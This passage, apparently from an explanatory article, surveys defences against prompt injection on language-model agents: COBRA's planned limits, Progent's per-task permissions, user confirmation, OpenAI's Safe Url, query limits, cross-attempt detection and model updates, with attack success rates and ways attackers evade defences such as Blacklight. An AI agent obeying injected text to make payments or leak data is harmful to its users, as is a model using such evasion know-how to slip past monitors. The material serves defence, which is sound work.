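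On the researchers' own set of 101 tasks, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against one with a separate planning model, and 0% against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of the second agent's performance on harmless tasks, though that agent had presumably already lost some performance by planning in advance. COBRA wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

The 0% is partly a result of the scoring, which counts an attack as successful only when a harmful action violates the limits in force and still gets through. The result is good evidence that the programs enforce the limits, but it can't show that the planning model always chooses the right limits. In four other benchmarks, COBRA stopped all 1,259 attacks covered by its threat model; another 53 fell outside it. Without a description of a site's operations, COBRA restricts only which sites the agent may contact, so an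 attacker who can misuse an approved site has more options.

### Permissions, confirmation and outgoing data

Simpler controls can also limit the damage, and they suit agents that can't plan everything in advance. The most direct is to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless the task requires a login, and to give it specific instructions instead of asking it to handle their email as it sees fit. If a bank caps the café assistant's spending at £300 a day, an attack that the owner discovers after a week can cost her at most £2,100, however thoroughly it fools the model. The cap would also block legitimate purchases above £300, such as a new coffee machine.

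A system called Progent has a language model write the agent's permissions for each task, since choosing them by hand would be tedious. A program checks each of the agent's tool calls against those permissions. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, tested Progent on three parts of AgentDojo with a small open model. The average success rate of a standard attack fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried an attack designed to persuade the permission-writing model that the harmful action was routine, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

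They don't claim that this proves Progent is robust. The disguise probably also made the injection less persuasive to the agent, and they tried only one hand-written template, with no trained attacker or long search. During attacks, the agent completed 27.1% of the users' tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Asking the user to confirm an action lets the agent keep a permission without using it unsupervised. Atlas is designed to ask before some consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. If the café owner is asked to confirm 20 actions a day and one attack reaches her in a year, she should refuse only one request in about 7,300. Narisetty and colleagues therefore want tests of defences to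 report how often each defence asks for approval.

When a payment needs an account number that no trusted source supplies, COBRA asks the owner for it while making the plan, before the agent has read any untrusted text. The attacker therefore can't influence how the agent phrases the question. But the owner could still copy the number from the fraudulent invoice, and COBRA would then treat it as coming from her.

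Controls on outgoing data protect against theft, which OpenAI says is the aim of most attacks it sees against ChatGPT. Its Safe Url system is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, for instance in a web address. ChatGPT then shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The system also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas. OpenAI says the agent's safety training usually makes it refuse before this point, but gives no figures for how often Safe Url misses a leak or interrupts a harmless task. Such a control also wouldn't stop an injection that deletes files, since no data leaves.

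### Making it harder for an attacker to learn

A provider can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets and how much the attacker learns from each one. *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2024) argues that making a model more robust is not enough against attackers who can query it repeatedly, and that a service must also consider each query in the context of earlier ones and sometimes withhold a truthful answer. The paper discusses machine-learning models in general and reports no tests on language-model agents, so it is uncertain how well the argument applies to them.

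Query limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. TAP's best injections against Gemini 2.5 each took 2,160 queries to develop, in tests that assumed no limits. At 100 queries a day, that would take one account 22 days, but an attacker with 22 accounts could finish in a day. Limits slow a trained attacker more. SEMA-Auto needed roughly 35,000 conversations, which would take one account almost a year at 100 a day. Limits do little against the search that Nasr and colleagues used, which often succeeded within 20 queries. A limit low enough to stop that search would also block honest users who get a lot of email.

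Refusals that don't reveal which filter blocked a message, or how close the message came to passing, make it harder for an attacker to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. OpenAI already withholds the agent's full reasoning from outsiders. However, Google's results suggest that an attacker can manage with very little feedback. TAP used only Gemini's output and was the most successful attack on Gemini 2.5, while the two attacks that used probabilities did worse. An attacker who tries to make an agent email them a document can also check whether it arrives. Refusals without a reason also make it harder for honest users to rephrase legitimate requests.

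An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid both restrictions. Shi and colleagues tested their three attacks against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections developed on the undefended model worked better against the defended one than injections developed against the defence itself. The researchers suspect these defences made the feedback too noisy to learn from without removing the weakness. An outsider can repeat this exactly only if the provider releases the model's parameters or sells access without the defence. Practising on a different model is less reliable, but it was enough for MemGhost, which never queried its victims' assistants.

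Detection across attempts keeps attackers from improving an attack through many small changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe Blacklight, a defence for classifiers that rejects a query if it resembles earlier ones too closely. Other researchers got past it by adapting existing attacks to avoid rejection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that changes that make a query look unrelated usually also interfere with the attack.

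Language-model attackers can easily reword a message, so a detector would have to compare techniques instead of wording. Trained attackers tend to repeat one technique, which might make them easier to detect this way, though this is untested. An attacker could also spread its attempts over many accounts. The provider would then have to compare messages from different customers, which would reduce their privacy somewhat.

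Suspending an account takes away the attacker's access, but a trained attacker keeps what it has learned and can use it from another account. Suspensions are also likely to hit honest users, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and its detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would suspend 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. In indirect injection, the malicious text appears in the victim's account. The provider can suspend the account where the attacker practised, if it can find that account, but suspending the café owner for receiving a fraudulent invoice would add to the harm.

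Regular updates also hinder the attacker by changing the agent it has learned to exploit. The move from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 cut the success rate of old injections from 92% to 18%, but 2,160 queries were then enough to develop a new one that worked 94.6% of the time on the calendar task. Without query limits, a program could send that many queries in hours. If limits and detection make this take weeks, a provider that updates its agent every few weeks may change it before the attacker finishes, unless the attacker can practise elsewhere.
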